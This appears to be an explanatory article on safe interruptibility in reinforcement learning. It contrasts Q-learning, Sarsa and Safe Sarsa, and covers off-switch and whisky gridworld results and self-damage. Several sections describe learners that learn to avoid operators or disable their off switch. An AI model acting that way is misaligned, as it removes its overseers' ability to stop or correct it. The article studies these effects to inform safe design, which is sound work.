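# Learning agents that disregard changes to themselves: safe interruption and blindness to self-damage

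## What does it mean for a learner to ignore changes to itself?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. Most of the theory assumes that any action the agent picks will happen. On real machines, an action sometimes doesn't happen because an operator presses the stop button or a worn motor fails to move when the agent picks "move left".

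Learning methods differ in how they treat changes to the agent. With some, the agent learns to expect the interference and avoid it. With others, it keeps choosing as if every future action will turn out as intended, no matter how often past actions have not. This makes the agent safe to interrupt, because it never learns to avoid the stop button, but also careless, because it never learns to avoid things that wreck its motor. Both effects appear in one term of the agent's update rule, so we explain that rule first.

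### States, rewards and Q-values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes an agent that acts in a loop. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new state. In one example, a robot collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back and recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot.

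The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. A Q-value is the total reward, discounted in this way, that a learner expects from taking a given action in a given state and continuing from there. A learner can make different assumptions about how it will continue, and much of this subject depends on which one it makes.

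The agent starts without accurate Q-values, so it has to try different actions to learn them. It usually picks a random action with some small probability ε, called the exploration rate, and otherwise picks the action with the highest current Q-value.

### Two update rules and one difference

Suppose the agent is in state s, takes action a, receives reward r and lands in state s′. Two classic methods, Q-learning (which Watkins introduced in 1989) and Sarsa, both use that experience to nudge the old Q-value towards a better one:

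| Method | Update |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · **max Q(s′, b)** − Q(s, a) ] |
| Sarsa | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · **Q(s′, a′)** − Q(s, a) ] |

α scales the size of each update. The bracket is the difference between the value the latest step suggests and the value the agent expected. The two rules differ only in the bold terms. In Q-learning, "max" means the largest Q-value among all the actions b available in s′. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent actually took in s′. The name Sarsa lists the update's inputs: state, action, reward, state, action.

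That term estimates all the reward that comes after s′. The agent has observed only one step of reward, so it takes the rest from its own table. Q-learning uses the highest entry for s′, which is the right value if the agent will take its best action there. That entry was learned the same way, so it assumes the best action at the following step too, and so on to the end. The whole estimate therefore assumes that the agent will always carry out the action it rates best.

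Now suppose someone takes control in s′ and forces a bad action. Q-learning records the bad result in the Q-value of the forced action. Since that action didn't have the highest Q-value in s′, the maximum doesn't change, and neither does the value of the step that led to s′. Sarsa updates that earlier step using the Q-value of the forced action instead of the maximum. If this happens often, the low Q-values reduce the value of the step before s′, then of the step before that, and the agent starts to avoid s′.

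Sutton and Barto show the difference on a small grid where the agent has to walk from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, and a step over the edge gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The exploration rate is 0.1, so the agent occasionally moves at random. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, and the agent keeps falling off. Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward during training. The only interference here is the agent's own exploration, which Q-learning ignores when it values each square. If the experimenter gradually lowers the exploration rate, both methods end up on the same path, because the agent's actual behaviour then matches its intended behaviour.

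The textbook terms for the contrast are off-policy and on-policy. An off-policy learner, such as Q-learning, learns the value of one policy, usually the best one, while following another. An on-policy learner, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the policy it is actually following. It does not necessarily follow that off-policy learners ignore interference and on-policy learners notice it.

That isn't quite right. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe a second version of Sarsa, which they call Virtual Sarsa. In s′ it draws a fresh action from the agent's own policy and uses the Q-value of that draw, whatever the agent really did there. This version is on-policy, yet once exploration fades it arrives at the same Q-values as Q-learning and ignores interference just as thoroughly. So the better dividing line is whether the update uses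 the intended next action or the executed one. (Usage varies: the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) puts "SARSA" alongside Q-learning as a method that ignores interference, and treats the version that reads the executed action as a variant. Here "Sarsa" on its own always means the version that reads the executed action.)

Langlois and Everitt show that even that version accounts for interference only with later actions, and chooses its current action as though it were certain to be carried out.

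### Ignoring is not disobeying

Here, a learner ignores a change to itself if it doesn't take the change into account when choosing actions. This doesn't mean it refuses orders. A Q-learner stops when an operator takes over its controls, because the override, not the policy, determines what the machine does. But the override doesn't change the agent's estimate of how good it is to go where overrides happen, so the next day it will go to the same spot and the operator will stop it again.

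A Sarsa learner stops just as promptly, but it takes the interruption into account when it learns. Each interruption that reduces its reward lowers the value of the steps that led there, so if the environment offers a way to avoid the operator or block the button, Sarsa can learn to take it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) therefore asks for an agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted again, even after many interruptions. The paper's proof that Q-learning can have this property is encouraging.

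A learner can ignore a change to itself even when it perceives signs that the change is coming. The state may well include the operator with a hand on the switch. A Q-learner can use that information to predict rewards and still value the situation by the best action available to it, as if the operator would never press the switch.

### Three things that can change

"Changes to itself" covers several different events. The simplest is a change in the executed action, where the policy picks one action and the machine does another. Langlois and Everitt model this by adding a function to the standard description of a learning problem. The function gives the probability that each action is executed, given the current state and the agent's policy. In textbook theory, it returns the policy's own probabilities. Any other function describes an action modification, such as a human override, a rule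 that blocks certain moves, or a defect in a robot's actuators. The learner can observe which action was executed without knowing the function.

The exploration rate is a setting inside the program, but outside events can change it too. In one test world in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a flask of whisky raises it to 0.9. If an agent has four possible moves and explores by picking evenly among them at random, it makes its preferred move 92.5% of the time at an exploration rate of 0.1, and 32.5% of the time at 0.9. Langlois and Everitt count exploration noise as another action modification, which seems fair, since the agent again takes an action other than the one with the highest Q-value. Unlike an override, the noise lasts and nobody is directing it.

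A deeper kind of change alters the stored values from which the program computes its policy. These are a table of Q-values in simple cases and the weights of a neural network in larger ones. A mild example is compression, where engineers round off a policy's numbers to fit it on small hardware, which introduces errors. If the agent learns from an exact copy and uses the rounded one only to act, this too is a gap between intended and executed action. It is worse if something overwrites the copy that the agent learns from. Both update rules read the next Q-value from that copy, so both then use a wrong number, and Sarsa's practice of looking up the action actually taken no longer protects it much. Leike and colleagues note that the possible changes range widely, from harmless edits in code that never runs to changes that crash the program.

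Here, an interruption is a temporary override by the agent's operators, and a correction is any interruption, shutdown or change of goal that authorised people make on purpose. Self-damage is a harmful change that the agent's own action causes to its body, exploration rate, policy or memory. A correction and an act of self-damage can change the same part of the agent.

### The line between agent and environment

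The update rules don't account for such events because the theory draws a boundary between agent and environment that only actions and observations (including rewards) can cross. Researchers call this the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. Leike and colleagues call the assumption behind it "dualistic" and explain that it fails in practice because the agent is a program running on a computer that is part of the environment.

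*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the idea informally with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and nothing that happens in it can alter him. He can treat himself as an indivisible atom and never think about himself. Emmy acts in the real world. She is inside the thing she is trying to influence, smaller than it, and made of the same material, so the world can change her and she can change herself.

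A dualistic agent, in their sense, stands outside its environment, like Alexei, and interacts with it through fixed channels. Their model case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not be part of any world it considers. An embedded agent, like Emmy, lacks clean input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts much like those of everything else.

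A Q-learner is a simple kind of dualistic agent. It has no complete model of its world and doesn't compare hypotheses about which universe it is in. Like Alexei, it calculates as if no event in the game could change its policy. Sarsa isn't embedded either, because it has no model of a motor or an exploration rate. Its value estimates average over the actions it actually took, so they fall if damage makes those actions worse.

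Sutton and Barto count a robot's motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will, though they let the boundary between agent and environment move with the purpose of the model. Where the boundary is drawn affects whether Q-learning takes damage to the robot into account. If "action" means the voltage that the program sends to the motor, a burnt-out motor is part of the environment, and Q-learning can learn to avoid burning it out as it would learn to avoid a wall. If "action" means the movement that the robot makes, the burnt-out motor affects which action follows from the policy's choice, and Q-learning ignores this effect because its update rule takes the maximum over actions.

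### The rain and the motor

Orseau and Armstrong begin with the example of a warehouse robot. It can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying boxes in is more important. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward.

In a simplified version of this example, the robot does one job at a time, there is no discounting, and the log records "shut down" as the robot's action whenever it is shut down. Outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and being shut down is worth 0. Sarsa averages the two, which values going outside at about 0.5, so the robot stays indoors and sorts boxes for 0.6. Q-learning uses the larger value, 1, so the robot goes out. The owners want it to go out, because they carry it in to keep it dry, not to discourage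 outdoor work.

Suppose instead that there is no rain and there are no people, and the robot can deliver a light crate for 0.6 or a heavy one for 1. Lifting the heavy crate strains its motor, and half the time the robot then stalls on the way and delivers nothing. The log again records what the robot did, so it shows a stall instead of the action the robot chose, which was to drive. Q-learning values the heavy crate at 1, so the robot lifts it every time. Sarsa values it at 0.5, so the robot takes the light one, which is what an owner would want.

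| Choice, against a safe alternative worth 0.6 | Q-learning | Sarsa | Value the owner wants it to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go outside, where people carry it in half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lift the heavy crate and stall half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two cases are the same problem for the update rules, because the rewards are the same and the intended action fails to happen half the time in both. The cases differ in who or what stopped the robot and why, but neither rule has a term for that.

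## Why does ignoring overrides make a learner safe to interrupt?

The warehouse robot's owners set its rewards so that it would go outside, but they accidentally changed the task each time they rescued it from the rain. Orseau and Armstrong treat this change as a bias that human intervention adds to the task, and look for learners that end up free of it.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" warns in a footnote that deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's log, the obvious remedy, is likely to add a bias of its own. If the robot is interrupted when it rains, the remaining log has no rainy trips, and the robot would learn as if it never rained.

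### Interruptions as a change of policy

Whether Q-learning ignores an interruption depends on how the interruption is recorded in the log. Suppose the rescue is recorded as something that happens after the robot goes outside, like the rain. Going outside is then a single action that earns 1 half the time and 0 half the time. Q-learning takes a maximum over actions, but it averages over the possible results of each action, so it too assigns going outside a value of 0.5, and the robot stays indoors.

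Orseau and Armstrong therefore model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy that leaves the facts about the world the same. During the interruption, a different policy chooses the actions, and the log looks as if the agent had decided by itself to stop.

Their interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function, I, takes the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether to interrupt. It might return 1 when the robot reaches the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal by remote control. The interruption policy, π^INT, determines what the agent does in the meantime, such as backing away from the cliff or stopping all movement. The last part, θ, is a probability that can change over time and limits how often an interruption takes effect. If π is the agent's own policy (the "base policy"), the agent takes action a with probability

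θI · π^INT(a) + (1 − θI) · π(a).

θ is the probability that pressing the button works, not the probability that someone presses it. If I is 1 and θ is 0.9, the agent still follows its own policy at one step in ten. Nobody would want an emergency stop to fail this often, but the proofs require some chance of failure, for a reason related to exploration.

All three parts belong to the agent's design, not its environment. The designers decide which signals count as interruptions, and Orseau and Armstrong suggest a digitally signed message as one such signal, so that a passer-by can't stop the robot. The scheme therefore assumes a designated channel, a route for authorised corrections that is separate from accidents and tampering.

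### Acting as if no interruption will come again

The best policy for an agent that people keep interrupting can mean either the policy that collects the most reward given that the interruptions will continue, or the one that would collect the most if they stopped. Engineers usually want a learner to find the first, because it collects the most reward in practice, but safe interruptibility requires the learner to find the second.

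The formal definition compares values at each moment of the agent's life. Let h be the history up to time t, with all its interruptions. Let V^π(h) be the discounted reward that the base policy π would collect from that point if nobody ever interrupted again, and let V*(h) be what the best possible policy would collect from the same point. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of θ that rises to 1 for which

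V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

A weaker version requires only that the average of this gap over time go to zero. Both versions start the two policies from the same history, because an interruption may have left the agent somewhere it would never have gone by itself, and that should not count against what it has learned.

The definition covers only changes to what the agent does, and not changes to what it is trying to achieve. Armstrong (2016), in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, a short post from before the paper's publication, separates the two by calling interruptibility safe policy change and corrigibility safe value change. (Corrigibility in the broader sense covers shutdown as well.)

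A simple way to satisfy the definition is to train the agent without interruptions until it finds the best policy, then freeze that policy and install the button. Orseau and Armstrong point out that the difficult case is an agent that keeps learning while in use, in a changing world, while people occasionally stop it.

### Why a reward maximiser learns to stay away

An agent can avoid a button without knowing what a button is. Orseau and Armstrong show this in an example with two states, two actions (a and b), and a discount factor of 0.5.

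In state s1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent in s1, while action a gives a reward of 1 and moves it to s2. In s2, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0. An operator may interrupt the agent in s2, with probability θ, and force it to take action b, but never interrupts in s1.

Without interruptions, an agent that always takes a collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2. Always taking b yields 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + …, which adds up to 1.8, so a is better.

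Now let θ be at least 0.5. The agent that takes a still gets a reward of 1 at the first step. At the second step it gets 1 at most half the time, and the discount halves that expected reward to at most 0.25. Each later step gives a reward of at most 1, so after discounting they add at most 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or 0.5. The total is at most 1.75, while always taking b is still worth 1.8, because the agent then never enters the state where interruptions happen.

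An agent that maximises its actual reward will therefore stay in s1 permanently, out of the operators' reach, for a gain of only 0.05 in expected reward. Even if the operators stopped interrupting it, it would keep collecting 1.8 when 2 was available. This gap of 0.2 never shrinks, so the agent fails even the weaker version of the definition.

### How one term decides the matter

Q-learning passes the test, and the proof follows the update rule closely.

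1. An interruption changes which action the agent executes, and so it changes which Q-values get updated and how often.
2. It doesn't change what follows from an action. If the agent executes b in s2, the reward and the next state are the same whether the agent chose b or the operator forced it.
3. The update moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′, b). The reward and the next state depend only on the executed action, and the maximum depends only on the table. So θ appears nowhere in the target.
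4. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the size of its updates shrinks at a suitable rate, the table therefore converges to the same values as it would without interruptions.
5. As exploration fades, the base policy picks the action with the highest of those values, which is the best action for an agent that nobody interrupts.

Sarsa fails at the third step, because its target depends on the executed action in s′, and so on θ. Once exploration has faded, Sarsa on average values the next state at

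θI · (average Q-value under π^INT) + (1 − θI) · (highest Q-value).

As θ approaches 1, the second part disappears wherever operators always interrupt. Sarsa correctly learns the value of each action under the interrupted policy and picks the actions with the highest value.

Orseau and Armstrong fix this by changing one term in the update, replacing the executed next action with the intended one. They call the resulting rule Safe Sarsa, and Langlois and Everitt later called it Virtual Sarsa.

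In the two-state example, the forced action b in s2 is worth 0 now and 2 from the next step on under Q-learning, so its discounted value is 0 + 0.5 · 2 = 1. Action a in s2 is worth 2. Q-learning uses the larger of these values to update s1, so taking a in s1 is worth 1 + 0.5 · 2 = 2. Sarsa uses the forced action's value, which is at most 1, so taking a in s1 is worth at most 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1.5.

| Learned values in s1, with θ close to 1 | Take a and risk interruption | Take b and avoid it | Choice |
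|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 1.9 | a |
| Safe Sarsa | 2 | 1.9 | a |
| Sarsa | at most about 1.5 | 1.8 | b |

(Action b is worth 1.9 to the first two because they assume that the agent will take the better action, a, from the next step on.)

### What the guarantee costs

The argument depends mostly on step 4, because interruptions limit exploration. If a supervisor stops the robot every time it nears a certain door, the robot never finds out what is behind the door, and its Q-values for going through it keep their initial values. θ therefore has to stay below 1, so that the button sometimes fails and the agent can keep learning in places where people keep pressing it.

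Orseau and Armstrong work out how often a press must fail. Suppose that the agent has visited a state n times, that it explores there with probability c/√n, and that a press fails with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. To try one particular action out of m, the agent has to pick it while exploring, and the press has to fail. The chance of both is at least cc′/(mn). The sum of 1/n over all visits grows without limit, so the agent will try the action infinitely often. If the failure rate shrank like 1/n instead, the chance would shrink like 1/n^1.5. The sum of these chances over all visits is finite, so the agent would eventually stop trying the action.

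With c′ equal to 1, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits to a state and 99% of the time after 10,000. The paper also gives a schedule that doesn't count visits, in which a press fails with probability c′/log t at time t. Reliability rises much more slowly under this schedule, to about 93% after a million steps and about 95% after a billion. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable from the start, but the agent then learns more slowly in the places where people interrupt it. The paper leaves open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

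The proof requires the agent to keep taking, forever, the actions that people press the button to prevent. This seems a serious drawback for a physical robot. The proof also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. That assumption fails if a robot goes over a cliff. However, Orseau and Armstrong prove the weaker version of the property for an idealised, uncomputable agent in a far larger class of environments. Langlois and Everitt add that when overrides can take any form, occasional random actions don't guarantee enough exploration, because an override can block the same action every time.

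The guarantee is also asymptotic. It applies to the behavior the agent eventually learns and sets no bound on how long the agent might keep avoiding the operators before then.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct. In the warehouse example it is, since the owners do want the robot outside. But people often interrupt a machine because it is doing something bad, and it may be doing that because the reward function favours it. A safely interruptible learner will do it again after every interruption, because the operators can use the button to take control but not to teach the agent anything.

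Some learners, such as policy-search methods, have no Q-values. They adjust a policy directly and keep the changes that raise total reward. Armstrong was optimistic in his post that there is usually a way to make any particular agent interruptible, but according to the paper, it is unclear whether an easy one exists for policy search. It isn't obvious which term to change, because total reward reflects everything lost to interruptions.

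Scheduled interruptions are a different problem. If a robot is switched off for an hour every night at 2 a.m., its owners want it to put down the crate it is carrying at 1:59, rather than act as though the interruption will never happen. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may need a completely different solution, since the agent has to take the interruption into account without resisting it.

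An override can also disturb an agent that learned nothing from it. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) compares matched pairs of simulated drone flights, one with an override of 10 or 20 steps and one without, to isolate the override's effects. The drone's policy is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. A separate experiment transplants that memory to distinguish the harm an override does to the network's representation of the situation from the effect of leaving the drone in a different place. The theorems on Q-learning and Sarsa don't cover this problem because they assume that the agent sees the full state at every step.

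### Several learners at once

Everything so far concerns a single learner. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam sits in the front car and often takes over to brake. Bob, in the car behind, never touches the controls. Adam can still brake when Bob's car is close, but he is afraid to. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, because avoiding the delay from Adam's braking outweighs the small penalty for driving too close.

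Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm doesn't help. For Bob's car, Adam's braking is an event in the environment, and Q-learning takes such events into account.

The definition also needs replacing, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and several learners may never settle on a best joint policy. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore look at single updates. Their version, dynamic safe interruptibility, requires that exploration continue forever even as θ rises to 1, and that the probabilities for the next Q-values, given the current Q-values, the state and the action, not depend on θ.

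Learners that use Q-learning or a similar rule meet both conditions if they see everyone's actions and keep a Q-value for each combination, but not if they see only their own actions. The proof that the latter fail uses a game in which two agents each pick 0 or 1 and get a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. If the second agent already prefers 1, playing 0 earns the first a reward only when the second is not interrupted and happens to explore, which becomes rarer as θ rises. The first agent therefore learns a low value for 0, although 0 is a good choice if both make it. A learner with a separate entry for "both play 0" would record a value of 1 there, regardless of the interruptions.

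The remedy is to tell every agent, at every step, whether any agent was interrupted, and to exclude the steps with an interruption from learning. This works, despite Orseau and Armstrong's warning against a similar kind of deletion, because interruptions in this model depend only on the situation before the action, not on how the action turns out. Deleting every step that ended in a certain state would make the agents learn as if that state were unreachable. The method also needs an accurate signal, and therefore a trustworthy record of who interrupted whom.

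El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their schedules for θ are very slow, because the schedules have to work even if operators try to interrupt every agent at every step. They leave the case of neural networks as an open question, and expect that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions push it into.

### What happens in finite time

Experiments can at least show whether the effect appears in finite time. The usual test is the off-switch world of Leike and colleagues. The agent has to walk through a narrow corridor to a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends at step 100. A button off the direct route disables the freezing. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores as 42 for the direct route, if nothing interrupts the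 agent, and 38 for the detour to the button. But a frozen agent scores −100, so the direct route averages −29. An agent that maximizes its actual reward would therefore press the button.

| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow (Q-learning with a neural network) | No | Leike and colleagues |
| A2C (on-policy, adjusts a neural-network policy) | Yes | Leike and colleagues |
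| Q-learning | No | Langlois and Everitt |
| Virtual (Safe) Sarsa | No | Langlois and Everitt |
| Sarsa | Yes | Langlois and Everitt |
| Evolution strategies (policy search) | Yes | Langlois and Everitt |

Leike and colleagues trained their agents for a million steps, and Langlois and Everitt trained theirs for a hundred million. The results match the theory, and those for A2C and evolution strategies suggest that the doubts about policy search were justified. Safe Sarsa was the least steady of the learners that left the switch alone, and its tendency to disable the switch rose again at the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate, which made individual runs fluctuate.

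Rainbow passed only after a small fix to how the program recorded interrupted moves. When the interruption replaced the agent's move to the left with a move up, the program had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", Rainbow would have learned that moving left on that tile often gets the agent nowhere. This is the same mistake as logging the warehouse rescue as a result of going outside.

These tests are also easier than the theorem's worst case. The tile lets the agent through half the time, so the agent has many chances to see the goal, and nobody had to raise θ towards 1 while it was still learning.

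An earlier experiment shows how much the set-up matters. Möhn trained Q-learning and a variant of Sarsa to balance a pole on a moving cart, and interrupted them whenever the cart went more than 1 unit to the right of centre. With interruptions, the cart's average position shifted left, from −0.07 to −0.16 for Q-learning and from −0.06 to −0.12 for Sarsa. He considers the experiment inconclusive. His interruptions also ended the episode instead of switching the policy, so the result doesn't count against the theorem in any case. Q-learning treats an early end to the episode as part of the environment, and can learn to avoid it by staying left.

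Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on the off-switch world, presented as a text grid, without explaining the rules or training the models on it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, close to the maximum, on the measure that counts only uninterrupted episodes. Its score did not show why it left the button alone, but its written reasoning did. The model had misread the map and taken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked straight onto the tile, and when it was shut down it concluded that the object "must have been picked up". A Q-learner, by contrast, leaves the button alone because of a term in its update rule, which one can read and check.

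## What harm does the same ignorance let through?

A Q-learning agent does not learn to interfere with its off switch because its Q-values assume that it will always be able to take its best action. For the same reason, its Q-values do not account for the loss when it wrecks its own motor and can no longer take that action. Where the update omits the loss depends on whether the damage is to the agent's actuators, its exploration rate or its stored values.

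### A worn motor

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it carries a crate. It can also carry two crates for a reward of 2, but this wears out its motor. From then on it can carry only one crate at a time, and on half of all steps it stalls and gets no reward. The robot trains in many long simulated runs, each starting with a new motor. Its state shows whether the motor is worn, the log records each stall as the executed action, and the discount γ is 0.9.

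Carrying one crate at every step is worth 10. With a worn motor the robot earns half as much, or 5, so carrying two crates is really worth 2 + 0.9 · 5 = 6.5. Since that is less than 10, the robot should never carry two.

Q-learning moves the value of carrying two crates towards r + γ · max Q(worn, b). The reward r is 2, because the damage hasn't reduced any reward yet. Whenever the robot does carry a crate with its worn motor, it earns 1 as before, so the learned value of that action is 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10. The learned value of stalling is 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9, which is lower and so doesn't affect the maximum. Carrying two crates therefore seems to be worth 2 + 0.9 · 10 = 11.

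| Learned values with a new motor | Carry one crate | Carry two crates | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10.9 | 11 | Two |
| Sarsa | 10 | 6.5 | One |

Even the entry for stalling understates the damage. It is only 1 lower than the entry for carrying, because it is calculated as if the robot will never stall again.

Langlois and Everitt extend the convergence result from interruptions to action modifications in general, including physical damage, as long as the agent keeps executing every action in every state. They conclude that such an agent will not detect or avoid self-damage.

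The condition matters if the motor fails completely, because the robot then never carries a crate in the worn state, and the table entry for doing so keeps its initial value. If the entry starts at 0, Q-learning values carrying two crates at only 2 and avoids it. If the entry starts at 10, Q-learning carries two crates as before. So a Q-learner that wears out its motor may still avoid destroying it, but only because of the initial values in its table.

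### Whisky and gold

Leike and colleagues' whisky world tests damage to an agent's exploration rate. The goal is a gold coin, and the scoring is the same as in their off-switch world. If the agent steps on a flask of whisky on the way, it gains 5 points, but its exploration rate rises to 0.9. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky, so it has the information it needs to adapt.

A drunk agent's random moves cancel out on average, so in open space it advances only about one square every ten steps. If the gold is six squares away, the agent needs roughly 60 steps instead of 6, and the extra steps lose it more than 50 points, while the drink is worth 5. The episode stops after 100 steps, so the agent may never reach the gold.

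When Q-learning updates the value of stepping on the flask, r includes the 5 points, and the maximum is the value of walking straight from the flask to the gold. Whisky doesn't change where a given move leads, so this maximum is the same whether the agent is drunk or sober. A wrong move gets a lower Q-value, but only because of the wasted step and the step needed to undo it. No Q-value includes the points lost by staggering around for 60 steps, because every Q-value assumes the agent walks straight to the gold from the next square on.

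Leike and colleagues ran two versions of Rainbow that differed in this term. The version with the Q-learning update drank the whisky, and the version with the Sarsa update learned to walk around it. Langlois and Everitt later found the same difference on a smaller grid, where they biased the drunk agent's random moves away from the goal to make the whisky harmful enough to be worth avoiding. The learners that drank it were the ones that had left the off switch alone.

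The result depends on how many actual steps of reward the agent adds up before it uses the table to estimate the rest. Rainbow normally adds up several, but Leike and colleagues cut this to one because with three the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky. A three-step target includes the rewards of two moves made while drunk, and takes the maximum only at the square where those moves end. Many programs called Q-learning use multi-step targets, and their estimates may reflect some of the damage that the one-step rule misses.

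Leike and colleagues ask whether anyone can design off-policy algorithms that withstand limited self-modification as well as on-policy ones do. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, offer a partial answer. Their agent looks for the policy that is best given that it will explore. It assumes that it will take its chosen action with probability 1 − α and follow a fixed exploration policy, such as picking moves at random, with probability α. In the Q-learning update, this means replacing the maximum with

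(1 − α) · max Q(s′, b) + α · (average Q-value in s′ under the exploration policy).

This target doesn't depend on the agent's actual next action, so the method can remain off-policy. If α is 0.9 wherever the agent is drunk, the reward lost to each likely stumble lowers the value of the square before it, and these losses add up all the way back to the flask.

Shani and colleagues allow α to differ between states, so their method could in principle handle the whisky. But someone has to set α beforehand, and setting it correctly for a drunk agent requires knowing what whisky does. The method accounts for a known amount of noise, but an agent using it doesn't discover that one of its own actions will make the noise worse.

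### A wiped memory

A worn motor and a high exploration rate both leave the Q-table intact. The master's thesis *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) describes a model in which the environment can also change the table. Each agent has a set of sensors, a set of actions and a "brain", which contains the learning rule and its memory. At each step the brain updates itself and picks an action. The environment then produces the next state and a new list of agents, so it can alter an agent's parts, create an agent or delete one. The model has no episodes, so damage lasts until something repairs it.

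One of Miles's test worlds is a grid where the agent earns 1 each time it reaches a goal and then returns to the start. A square of "soap" clears the agent's Q-table. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and lands on the soap in s′. The program then computes the usual correction:

r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a).

The soap gives no reward, so r is 0. If cleared entries are set to 0, the maximum is also 0, and so is Q(s, a), the agent's earlier estimate of what this step was worth. The correction is therefore 0. The agent has lost everything it had learned, including the estimate that would have made the outcome look worse than expected. Sarsa's correction is also 0, because it reads the same empty table. The next visit would also erase any warning about soap that the program had stored.

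In Miles's experiment, the Q-learner did not learn to avoid the soap and collected little reward.

If the damage affects only some entries, the agent can repair them by practising, but the Q-values will not include the reward it loses while doing so. Suppose something lowers the best entry in s′. For a while the step leading to s′ looks worse, and the agent may avoid it. Once the agent has explored s′ often enough to relearn the entry, the step looks as good as it did before. Damage that inflates an entry is more dangerous in the short run, because the maximum selects that entry and makes the corrupted state look attractive.

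Miles also tested whisky with a permanent effect, and the Q-learner failed to avoid it. He then added "java", a drink that lowers the exploration rate to 0.05. He reports that the Q-learner learned to drink the java and avoid the whisky, which he attributes to the agent's intact memory.

The update rule suggests a different explanation. Neither drink gives a reward, and the maximum is the same whether the agent is drunk or sober, so there is no evident reason for the Q-values to favour java. But a drunk agent wanders until it steps on the java, while a sober one walks to the goal and seldom steps on the whisky unless it is on the route. That alone would keep the agent sober most of the time. Miles measures total reward, which would rise under either explanation.

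Another of his worlds resembles a computer's file system. The agent earns reward by sorting files, some of which are programs that modify the agent if it runs them. One gives it a faster sorting method, one removes its ability to sort, and one clears its Q-table. A Q-learner that could run the programs lost its ability to sort and ended up earning no reward, while one that couldn't run them did well enough with its original, slower sorting method.

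### Damage that Q-learning does notice

The robot with the worn motor went wrong because its log recorded "stall" as a separate action. If the log records the intended action instead, each stall counts as an outcome of trying to carry a crate, and Q-learning assigns a value of 5 to carrying a crate with a worn motor. Carrying two crates is then worth only 6.5, so the robot carries one.

Q-learning can therefore learn about damage that changes the result of a recorded intended action, but it misses damage that changes which action the log records. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the program recorded the moves the agent intended before the whisky interfered, Q-learning would learn to avoid the flask. Recording intended actions is thus a possible remedy, though it doesn't help with soap, which erases whatever the agent has learned from its log.

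### Adapting to damage and foreseeing it

Simulated robots can learn to recover from faults, which may seem to contradict this. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues, 2024) compares PPO, a widely used on-policy method, with SAC, an off-policy method that learns Q-values. The researchers trained simulated robots, damaged them, and then let them continue learning. The faults to a four-legged robot included a nearly locked ankle and a lower leg cut in half. Both methods recovered well, and SAC was often much faster. With the locked ankle, SAC took the equivalent of 1.2 days to reach a level that PPO reached after about 10 days.

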